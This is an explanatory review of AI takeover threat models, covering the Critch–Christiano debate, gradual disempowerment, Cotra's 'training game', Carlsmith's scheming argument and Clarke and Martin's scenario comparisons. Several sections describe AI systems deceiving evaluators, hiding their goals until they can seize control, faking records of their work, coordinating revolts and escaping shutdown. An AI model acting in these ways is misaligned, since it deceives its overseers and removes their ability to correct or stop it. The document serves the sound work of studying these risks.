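Christiano objected in the comments that Critch's companies do not behave as if they were aligned with their owners. An aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of its income, but it would still hand resources to its shareholders when they wanted them. He asked at what point such a company would start to act against its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned chief executive should work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories, and should explain to the board where events were heading.

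Critch replied that the board would already have told its automated chief executive to consult it less, because meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down together, but none manages to arrange it. Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. An alignment value of 0.9999 looks close to perfect, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors as they build up, which is the point in dispute.

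Christiano considered it a textbook case of misalignment when an AI chief executive keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. His disagreement with Critch is partly about the word "misalignment", since they described much the same behaviour. But they also recommended different work. Christiano wanted more research on getting one system to do what its users intend, while Critch wanted more on helping groups reach agreements.

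They also disagreed about how much an actor gains by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. When their wealth has grown 10,000-fold, yours has grown about 6,900-fold, so your share of the total has fallen by roughly a third, though Christiano's quick estimate was a half. You could therefore spend five times as much of your income as they do on other things and still keep at least about half of your original share of a far richer world.

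Critch worried that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could, and would gradually take over. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why competition would favour an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals, since it would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But ordinary companies make deals like that too, and the example doesn't explain why their owners would lose control.

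The AI researcher Carl Shulman added that a few governments control most of the world's economy and military force, and that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest and competent AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders that the current course would kill everyone, including them. Shulman thought the leaders would then have both the means and the motive to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

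Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about the Production Web as Critch told it, because it is hard to see why reliable advisers would let their own clients starve without a clear warning. But competition is still an important part of the explanation. Shulman agreed that it was the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and he accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice. Better alignment would remove much of the danger in Critch's story, and companies and governments would be more likely to wait for it if they faced less competition.

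### Who commands the army?

Shulman's appeal to powerful governments holds only if their armed forces still obey them. Two years earlier, in the comments under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that he thought the post's quiet language misled readers into imagining a future with no robot armies. A Vox article had described the post's first scenario as one of human irrelevance. But if AI systems run the world against people's wishes, Shulman argued, they must also control whatever military force matters by then. Otherwise, people could use that force to take the world back.

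Christiano agreed that Part I was misleading in this sense. He had concentrated on the last period in which people could still change course, and he thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year. He didn't want to focus on a robot army because that makes the problem look too easy. Developers can probably train systems not to kill people on camera, but it is much harder to train them not to lead society somewhere people would reject if they understood it. He also expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to lose than a straightforward war.

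Shulman answered that readers should understand both how people get onto the bad path and where it leads. He also doubted that people could stay only partly in control for long. If their AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to improve alignment further and undo earlier damage, such as social media that manipulates users into clicking. If people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China but people still controlled Japan's robot army.

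His objection points to a question that the quiet stories tend to neglect, which is what would stop a government from shutting the systems down. Critch's factories are "well-defended", but the slow versions don't explain who defends them or when governments allowed it. A government with a loyal army can close a factory, even one that makes very cheap goods. This is much harder if the same companies make and maintain the army's weapons, or if closing the factories would leave the government's own citizens without food. For a gradual loss of control to become permanent, people must depend on the systems too much to stop them, or the systems must be able to resist by force.

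### From stories to institutions

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues turned these stories into a general argument, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them directly, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. If AI systems fill the roles that institutions now need people for, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no AI system is trying to gain power.

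The argument covers three parts of society:

- Companies need workers, and they need customers who can pay. If AI systems do most of the work, wages may shrink as a share of income, and more of the economy may produce for machines and their owners.
- Ideas have always needed human minds to spread. If AI systems write much of what people read and also pass ideas to one another, harmful ideas can spread without having to benefit any human community.
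- Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated police has less to fear from a strike or a mass refusal to obey orders.

Problems in one area can make problems in another harder to fix. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments can shape what people believe about both. In this account, Christiano's city could still measure crime properly and the companies could still obey their owners, but most people would lose influence because nobody with power needed them any more.

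The best objection, already raised in the debate over Critch's story, is that people who own shares, can vote and have honest AI advisers keep those advantages when they stop working. Their advisers could warn them that their influence was slipping and help them organise to protect it. The people who own or command the AI systems might also remain firmly in charge while everyone else lost power. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but it would not count as an AI takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition. The argument therefore has to explain why those people would lose control too.

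Kulveit replied in early 2025 that sceptics often move the problem from one institution to another. Asked about the economy, they expect governments to redistribute the wealth. Asked about governments, they rely on voters and public opinion, and asked about public opinion, they expect aligned AI systems to keep people well informed. He also objected to leaving the whole problem for future AI systems to solve. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on one institution and assumes the others will keep working well. It is less effective against Shulman, who relied on leaders wanting to stay alive and having truthful advisers, rather than on institutions continuing to need people.

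Countries that rely on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many are authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on its taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and serve in its army, and full automation would remove that need as well.

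## How could systems that behave well in training turn against people later?

In the gradual stories, people can lose control even when AI systems do exactly what their training rewarded. Part II of *What failure looks like* adds systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal, and behave well because that is the best way to gain influence. Bostrom described a single superintelligence using this strategy, while Christiano thought it might appear in many of the AI systems people already rely on for everyday work.

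### From good scores to a cascade

In machine learning, a policy is a system's way of choosing what to do in each situation. Training searches a huge number of policies, keeping and refining those that score well. Eventually it reaches policies that understand the world well enough to plan. Suppose one of them aims to gain influence and another aims only to do the job. The first does the job as well as the second, because a system that fails in training never gets any influence. Both get the same score, so the developers can't tell them apart by score.

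"Influence" here means power in general, not just skill at persuading people. Shulman compared the process to natural selection, saying systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed unless somebody removes them.

Christiano did not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training makes small changes to policies that already succeed, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. If it still misunderstands the task slightly at that point, though, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small improvement in its understanding. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by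 default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

Testing can make the problem worse, because if a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain it. Christiano compared attempts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system. These attempts work only as long as whoever is doing the suppressing can outthink the influence-seekers. Once AI systems reason better than people, companies will have to automate much of this work, and the automated inspectors may also become influence-seekers.

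At first, influence-seekers gain most by being useful. They make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Their incentives change once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A system may then expect to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems stop behaving as intended and make the original shock worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, and frightened people add to the breakdown. He called this a correlated automation failure. Unlike an ordinary industrial accident, it leaves behind powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of.

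AI systems with different jobs, such as policing and shipping, could turn against people at the same moment for at least two reasons. A system that rebels alone is easy to shut down, so each does better by waiting until others rebel. Many companies may also use copies of the same few models, which would share any bad goal. If nothing linked the systems' behavior, a shock would be more likely to cause scattered failures that people could repair.

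Christiano also described a version with no open conflict. Police forces, government offices and armies become more automated, until military leaders give an order and it is ignored. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of automated system. Shulman's question about who commands the army is hard to answer in this scenario, because a government might not learn that it had lost control until it tried to use force.

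### Alex and the training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described the training process much more concretely. A fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research from a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate what people do at a keyboard. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, giving Alex numerical rewards for how well it does at tasks such as solving maths problems, playing games, writing software and giving business advice. Some rewards are automatic, such as the score in a game, but many depend on what human evaluators think of the result.

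Cotra assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself. She also assumed a "naive safety effort", in which Magma works hard to stop Alex from lying, breaking the law or promoting extremism in everyday use, but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She concluded that takeover would be more likely than not under these assumptions, though she did not necessarily expect companies to race ahead or be so naive about safety.

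By the end of training, Alex understands that it is a machine-learning model and knows a lot about the people who judge it. Cotra called this situational awareness. It is hard to avoid because Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research and be a helpful assistant, and both require this knowledge.

Alex can use the same knowledge to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators, including on safety, and knowingly disregarding what they want whenever that would earn more reward. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by lying about it or downplaying it. Magma's evaluators would have blind spots too. Suppose they misjudge 20 tasks in every 1,000. An honest system loses reward on those 20, while a system that plays the training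 game tells the evaluators what they want to hear and loses nothing. If better evaluators misjudge only two, the honest system still scores lower. The two systems score the same only if the evaluators make no mistakes.

Punishing bad behaviour has a similar limit. Suppose a lie earns one point if nobody notices and loses ten if somebody does, while honesty earns nothing. Lying then scores better on average when the chance of discovery is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If Magma raises the penalty to 100 points, that threshold falls to about 1%. Alex now has a reason to lie less often, but the lies that still raise its expected score are the ones Magma is least likely to discover. Cotra expected the same thing if Magma caught Alex trying to seize power too early. A large penalty would probably make Alex more patient, and researchers would see fewer warning signs.

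Training might not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Penalties could instead give Alex a general aversion to deceit, and some people had suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple strategy for a network to learn. She thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist would miss a strategy that reliably earned more reward.

Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, which speed up research, including on computer chips and on Alex itself. The changes soon become so fast and unfamiliar that Magma's staff struggle to understand them, and they can reward Alex only for crude signs of success, such as higher profits. Eventually the copies become powerful enough to take control of the rewards and defend that control, which would bring them more reward than any honest work.

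Cotra argued that even if Alex doesn't care about reward, it would still have a reason to take over, because almost any other motives would be easier to satisfy without human control. Alex might have learned to care about people, but even then it would have had to play the training game to keep its score up, so training would have given that motive no particular advantage over many others. On this account, takeover happens because Alex applies its skills well in a new situation. The problem would therefore get worse as models become better at handling unfamiliar situations, whereas many other safety problems would shrink.

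Cotra expected reality to be messier than her simplified scenario. In her main forecast, progress is slower, and companies train many specialised models through years of real use. That would give developers more time to experiment and improve their methods, but she thought models would still have an incentive to play the training game.

Clymer (2025) tells a similar story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, but relies less on naive developers. A company uses a self-improvement loop to train a model called U3, which soon automates most of the company's research. Its staff worry about whether U3 is aligned and can't understand its internal reasoning, but they continue because companies and countries are competing. U3 pretends to cooperate while it pursues other goals, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of the company's computers. Clymer better explains why people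 continue after the danger becomes visible. The story is also close to Bostrom's fast takeover, so readers who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen have the same reason to doubt this story.

### Could ordinary systems win by numbers?

Even if many AI systems wanted power, they would still have to be able to take it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) set aside why AI systems would attack and asked whether they could win. He argued that they would not need to be much more intelligent than people to do so. His argument relies on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one.

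He took his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that training the first such model takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Divided among many copies, it could run roughly 300 million of them for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

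The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two amounts of computing power. If each copy needed ten times as much, the same total would run about 30 million copies, which is still a very large workforce but no longer comparable to the world's population. The copies also would not necessarily be allies. Karnofsky stipulated that they would coordinate against people, and much of his conclusion follows from that.

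He used the same assumption to answer the objection that different companies and countries would have their own AI systems and would keep one another in check. Such a balance works if each system is loyal to its owner. If the systems have more in common with one another than with their owners, the balance that matters is between all the AI systems and all the people. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that AI systems might be unusually good at cooperating because they could merge their goals or become copies of one another. But copies that begin with the same goal might interpret it differently after years of work for rival owners, and any loyal system could report an attempt to organise a revolt.

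People could switch off the computers, so Karnofsky thought AI systems would need at least one place where they could run without being shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or stay on a company's servers and fake the records of their work. He compared them to a population that avoids hopeless uprisings against its government and waits until enough people are ready to act together. This scenario is plausible once AI systems run much of the economy and control some weapons, but harder to believe while a few data centres hold most of their copies and people watch them closely.

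Kokotajlo considered a different way to win, in which one project pulls ahead of the others even though progress is gradual. He published the argument in 2019 and later corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He supposed that AI progress might resemble the Industrial Revolution, but run 10 to 100 times as fast. During the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world, so an AI project might need a lead of only about four months to three years. Leads of that size are fairly common between companies, and a leading project could keep its discoveries secret.

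The mistake was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 30 useful ideas a year, and one project is three years ahead because it has 90 that nobody else has. If the world speeds up to 300 ideas a year, everyone else can produce 90 in less than four months, and the project would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compared the rivals to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. When most progress comes from public research, both projects speed up at the same moment, and the lead in time shrinks.

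Kokotajlo wrote that his "original argument was wrong", although he still thought one company might get far enough ahead if it did about 30% of the important research. Once its own AI systems had gained control of it, the company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. When he wrote this, however, he found a version of Christiano's part II the most plausible way for things to go badly. He asked readers what "correlated automation failure" might be a euphemism for, and explained in a comment that he had in mind AI systems forming a coalition and launching a coup.

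### The counting argument

These stories depend on how often training produces a system that behaves well only as a way to gain power. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a system a schemer and distinguishes it from one that tries to score well in training only because it wants reward on the current task. A reward-seeker may lie to its evaluators, but it has less reason to give up reward now for power later.

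Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that training with standard methods on a wide range of long, realistic tasks would produce a schemer, if the model is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. His main reason is a counting argument that develops Christiano's remark about narrow targets. If behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, a system might do it to pursue almost any long-term goal. Far fewer goals would lead a system to perform well without scheming, so other things being equal, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. In a looser version, which Carlsmith found more convincing, a model could end up scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it.

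Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. They gave the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions give the right answer to all 992 problems, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most of the rest. Networks trained on this task still learn to add numbers they have not seen, although someone who merely counted functions would expect them to memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Researchers have also deliberately produced networks that do well on the training examples and no better than chance on others. These bad networks are often close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

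Belrose and Pope argued that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely when nobody has shown that training picks among them at random. They also doubted that a future AI would have a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with anything. In their view, a goal is mostly a convenient description of how a system behaves, so a system that learned good behaviour would have good goals in every practical sense. They put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

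Defenders of the counting argument answered that it should count networks, not functions. Suppose a tiny network has ten on-off settings. If a simple rule fixes three of them, the other seven can take any value, so 128 networks follow the rule. If a complicated rule fixes eight, only four networks follow it. Addition is much simpler than a huge table of unrelated answers, so counting networks correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. One commenter argued that this method still favours schemers, because picking a goal at random when training begins is a fairly simple specification, and the best way to achieve any such goal would be to scheme and give the right answers during training.

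Carlsmith had already given reasons to think that schemers gain little from having simpler goals. Schemers and honest systems both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer's goal can be simpler only in how it uses those concepts. A schemer also has to reason about how to hide its goal and when to act, which may lower its score in training. Before a system understands that it is in training, training will penalize a goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. Scheming may also fail to protect a system's goals, because training can keep changing them even while the system behaves well. He thought developers could make scheming less likely by using shorter tasks, or by testing and correcting a model more aggressively before it understands its situation.

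Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals doesn't by itself give a probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes this explicit by limiting the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. But Belrose and Pope's objection mainly removes a reason to expect scheming, and a figure of 0.1% needs evidence that scheming is rare. They offered some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is weak evidence about advanced systems, since a language model can already give the opposite answer when a user changes one word in a question. Carlsmith's 25% is also a personal judgement, and it applies only to systems that already have coherent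 goals and understand their situation, which Belrose and Pope did not assume.

Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. A small change to training can therefore correct a wrong goal when the goal produces visible mistakes. But this system was far too simple to scheme. A schemer that wanted something else entirely would also collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so training would have no visible mistake to correct.

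## Which assumptions separate the scenarios?

Training can correct a wrong goal only if the goal causes visible mistakes while people still have time to act. Bostrom's superintelligence leaves them almost no time. In Christiano's stories they have years, and they still lose control. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, found that three variables were enough to tell apart the seven stories they compared:

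- Speed: whether AI capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest.
- Number: whether one system takes over or several do.
- Misalignment: whether the systems' goals go wrong through outer or inner misalignment.

All seven stories involve systems that are capable in many fields and can carry out long-term plans in the physical world. Clarke and Martin thought systems unable to plan could hardly take control of the future, but left open whether such systems might cause a catastrophe in some other way.

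Later that month, Martin wrote a follow-up, with Clarke's help, about the conditions each scenario depends on. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (Martin and Clarke, 2021) summarises the four conditions it covers. Crucial decisions are the human choices without which the takeover would not happen. Competitive pressure is the incentive to deploy AI systems despite the danger. Takeover capability is how powerful the systems must be to take over. Hackability is how far people can correct misaligned systems with incremental fixes, not how easily computers can be broken into.

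The table combines both posts. Its entries are Clarke and Martin's interpretations, and they warned that they might have misread other people's stories.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Takeover capability needed | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence (Bostrom) | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | Build it and perhaps release it | Matters little after release | Very high, starting from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
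| Flash Economy (Critch) | Sudden jump, over months | Several | Outer | Build it and share or leak the breakthrough | Strong, especially against regulation | Enough to win after building their own infrastructure | Perhaps high, but there is little time for fixes |
| Getting what you can measure (Christiano, Part I) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Automate widely, respond poorly to warning signs | Fairly strong | Almost none, as people hand over power | Intermediate |
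| Constant repairs (Christiano, April 2021) | Gradual | Many | Outer | Automate widely, answer small disasters only with patches | Fairly strong | Enough to seize sensors and defeat resistance from inside the economy | Intermediate, but lower than in Part I |
| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Outer, with a cruder objective | Automate widely, respond poorly to small disasters | Very strong | Somewhat less than in the repairs story | Intermediate, but people make less effort to fix things |
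| Influence-seekers (Christiano, Part II) | Gradual | Many | Inner | Automate widely, respond poorly to worsening disasters | Strong | Lower, as systems strike during a crisis | Low |
| One project pulls ahead (Kokotajlo) | Fast progress, but no jump | One | Outer or inner | Concentrate research in one project | A race for military or economic dominance | Very high, as it must also beat rival AI systems | Too low to align the leading system in time |

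### What takes the place of the sudden jump

Martin's main result is that slow takeover scenarios assume strong competitive pressure and a failed response to warnings instead of a sudden jump in capability. They need both assumptions because, without the jump, people have years to stop deploying the systems.

The AI systems in the slow scenarios don't need to be as capable. A superintelligence that starts on an isolated computer needs extraordinary skill at persuasion or hacking to take over. Systems that already run factories and control drones need much less skill, and in Christiano's Part I they never have to defeat anyone. Kokotajlo's scenario falls between these, because its winner starts with plenty of resources but has to overcome other advanced AI systems as well as people.

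It is hard to judge whether competition could be strong enough, and Martin offered two historical comparisons that point in opposite directions. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons but did not use them in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage. If misaligned AI looked as dangerous, its developers might hold back too. Fossil fuels are the pessimistic comparison. The world kept industrialising after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s, because the benefits were immediate and much of the harm would come later and fall on other people.

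For AI to resemble nuclear weapons, people would need a clear precedent for the disaster, a short delay between the mistake and the damage, and confidence beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. Christiano's Part I has none of these, so climate change is the better comparison. For Part II, Martin assumed that early influence-seekers would cause a worsening series of disasters, which would give people a clear precedent. But systems that can plan far ahead might cause very few disasters. For example, the factory and its auditors in the repairs story would hold off on colluding if both could foresee that somebody would eventually find out. Part II is more plausible with such patient systems than with the disasters Martin assumed.

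A story also becomes less plausible if many separate decisions all have to go wrong, just as each added step made Gwern's story less plausible. Competition weakens this objection because the decisions are no longer independent. A company that automates to keep up with its rivals will have the same reason to ignore a warning a year later.

### The sensory window

Three of the slow stories involve outer misalignment, but the objectives in some are much worse than in others. To compare them, Clarke and Martin described a training objective as a "sensory window", meaning the measurements that give a trained system its information about the world. The window might include camera feeds, human ratings, unemployment figures and opinion polls. Training favours systems that make these measurements look good, and anything outside the window has no effect on the score.

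In the policing example, the system could reduce reported burglaries by having victims beaten until they stopped reporting them. If the city also scored the system on hospital admissions for assault, the beatings would count against it.

Clarke and Martin ranked Christiano's Part I as having the best window, followed by his repairs story and then the Production Web. The Production Web comes last because its systems are trained for output and not for human approval at all. They expected a poorer window to have three effects.

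- **An earlier point of no return.** A system needs less capability to take control without the takeover showing up in its measurements. The companies in the Production Web don't have to fool their sensors at all, so they can start using up essential resources as soon as people can't stop them.
- **A higher chance of extinction.** For Part I, Clarke and Martin guessed that there was about an even chance that the systems would leave some people alone, since killing everyone would be hard to hide from so many measurements. They thought this much less likely in the repairs story. In the Production Web, keeping people alive gets in the way of production, and extinction is the only likely outcome.
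- **More warning shots, or worse ones.** Training discourages an accident only if it lowers the score, and a poorer window misses more accidents. This assumes that companies deploy systems before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. Clarke and Martin found that plausible because companies want to start making money early.

The first post concluded that the repairs story needs somewhat more competitive pressure than Part I, or faster progress, because more warnings make the failed response harder to explain. The follow-up concluded that it needs less pressure, because people in that story put so much work into repairs. Both conclusions can be right if they concern different pressures. Companies may feel strong pressure to keep deploying AI but little pressure to skip repairs, a difference that a single column for competitive pressure doesn't show.

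The ordering also combines how much a window covers with how hard it is to fake. A few measurements that a city's policing system can't tamper with might protect residents better than ten thousand cameras that the system runs, although the measurements would miss more of what the city cares about.

Better measurements would help less against the influence-seekers in Part II, whose goals may have nothing to do with the window. They only have to look good until people can no longer take back control. Clarke and Martin therefore expected the point of no return to come even sooner than in the outer misalignment stories. It would come sooner still if the systems learned similar goals or were good at cooperating, because they could then combine their abilities.

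### Fixes that work for a while

Martin argued that the danger is highest when misalignment is moderately hard to fix. If small fixes always work, developers can keep correcting their systems until they have safe advanced AI. If fixes never work, early systems fail repeatedly, and people may slow down while the systems are still weak. But if fixes work on weaker systems and then stop working, each success gives people a reason to deploy more systems and trust them with more decisions. The first failure they can't repair then comes from a system that is already powerful, as happens in Christiano's repairs story.

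The hopeful conclusion of this argument assumes that people will stop when nothing works. Under strong competition they might deploy the faulty systems anyway, and low hackability would then be worse. Even if they did stop, they might only postpone the problem until somebody found a method that worked a little better.

It is also hard to tell the safe case from the dangerous one in advance. If developers find and repair twenty faults in today's systems, they will see the same record whether fixes will keep working or will fail on systems ten times as capable. That record counts against the view that fixes never work, but developers can't use it to choose between the other two cases without some reason to think that future faults will resemble present ones. Martin thought that existing methods of training systems on human judgement pointed towards the middle case, for the reasons Christiano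 gave in his story. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* replaces the three cases with a ten-level scale, from alignment that happens by default to alignment that is impossible in theory.

A reader of the first post doubted that competition would lead to takeover. The reader argued that AI systems in an economy gain resources by providing things others will pay for, and that people had also feared Standard Oil and IBM would end up owning everything. The reply was that competition could well work out if misalignment is hackable enough, because people could punish bad behaviour by withholding the resources that systems seek. Many competing AI systems could then coexist with people indefinitely. The reply added that, unlike the old monopolies, systems seeking power for themselves could make the problem keep getting worse.

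### Changing one assumption

Martin also used his four conditions to invent new scenarios. One starts from Kokotajlo's story and mainly lowers the capability needed for takeover from very high to very low. In the original, a project must pull far ahead of all others before its AI system can take over. In the new version, the winner is not much more capable than its rivals but has one exceptionally good trick, such as a new way to manipulate people or break into computers.

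With that change, no project needs a long lead or a large share of the world's research, so a government that watched only the leading company could miss the threat. The number of projects matters more than the size of the largest. If twenty companies each had a 2% chance of producing a system with such a trick, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%. The winning system wouldn't have to be capable in many fields, although all seven original stories assume that it is.

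In exchange, the scenario requires society to have a weakness that one system can exploit before anyone else finds and repairs it. Rivals that are nearly as capable would be looking for the same weakness, some of them to fix it. Martin thought such weaknesses plausibly exist, since people are vulnerable to viruses and sometimes easy to manipulate. But he also suspected that tools such as persuasion have hard limits.

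If each of the seven variables in the table had only three settings, there would be 2,187 combinations. Many would make no sense, but the best-known stories clearly cover only a small part of the rest. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, morphological analysis, to build five scenarios for policymakers from an explicit list of parameters. It includes futures in which AI capabilities stop improving, which a comparison of takeover stories would leave out.

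### When small disasters do damage

A small disaster can be a warning shot that gives people a reason to act, but it may also damage the institutions that would have to respond. In Martin's "compounding disasters" scenario, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and people lose trust in both. Autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. Misalignment might still be easy to fix, but by then nobody is able to try, and later systems can take over without being especially capable.

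Two other works extend the idea to outcomes that don't require a takeover. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes "decay" scenarios, in which AI makes civilisation more fragile through failing infrastructure, unrest over lost jobs, misinformation and cheap, powerful weapons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an overt takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economic and political structures until society can't recover.

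The objection is good, but it applies to some disasters much more than others. If an automated financial adviser steals its clients' money, the cause is clear and the courts still work, so people can learn from it. If AI systems have flooded the news with false reports, people may never agree on what happened or who caused it. A series of accidents could also do more harm than a single accident of the same total size if each happens before people have recovered from the last. A scenario should therefore specify how many warning shots there are and what they destroy.

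### Sorting by technical cause

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), by DeepMind safety researchers, summarised a larger set of existing accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A companion DeepMind post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorted these accounts differently, by the technical cause of the misalignment and the path from there to catastrophe.

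The two main technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, are close to outer and inner misalignment. In specification gaming, a system exploits a flaw in how its developers score it. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting system did when it ran to the right past the coin. The path is either power-seeking by misaligned systems or harmful interaction among many systems. Bostrom's pi machine and Christiano's influence-seekers follow the power-seeking path, although Clarke and Martin separate them by speed and number.

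The DeepMind team wanted to choose better research projects. Its scheme suits that purpose because a flawed score and a misgeneralised goal may need different technical remedies. Clarke and Martin's variables would be more useful to a government deciding how soon it must act. Some of the DeepMind team also agreed on their own threat model, which resembles Cotra's. In it, a large model fine-tuned on human feedback becomes a planner with the wrong goals, seeks power and deceives its overseers, and the people in charge don't understand this in time.

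Sorting by cause also involves judgement. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a table of risk models compiled by an intern at EffiSciences, criticises the DeepMind categories as too coarse. For example, DeepMind had classified one scenario as specification gaming, while the intern thought it was closer to goal misgeneralisation. Competitive pressure is the most frequently cited social cause in the cheat sheet, which fits Martin's result, but the intern used the term for all sorts of harmful social dynamics. The count also reflects only what authors chose to write about, and many of them had read one another's work.

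### Which scenarios researchers found likely

A survey from August 2020 gives some idea of how specialists weighed these stories. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied, a response rate of 56%. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Clarke and Martin later gave the average answers:

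| Scenario | Mean share of probability |
|---|---|
| Fast takeover by one superintelligence | 16% |
| Getting what you can measure (Christiano, Part I) | 18% |
| Influence-seekers (Christiano, Part II) | 16% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The three takeover scenarios together received about half of the probability. Individual estimates varied widely, so the even split among the three does not mean that the typical researcher thought them equally likely. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

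Since starting work in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. They may have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or decided that some other catastrophe would probably come first. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up.

The survey is good evidence that specialists disagreed in 2020, but weak evidence about which scenario is most likely. Most of the people asked worked at organisations concerned with AI safety or governance, and those who found the question silly had little reason to answer. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom found that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around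 7%.

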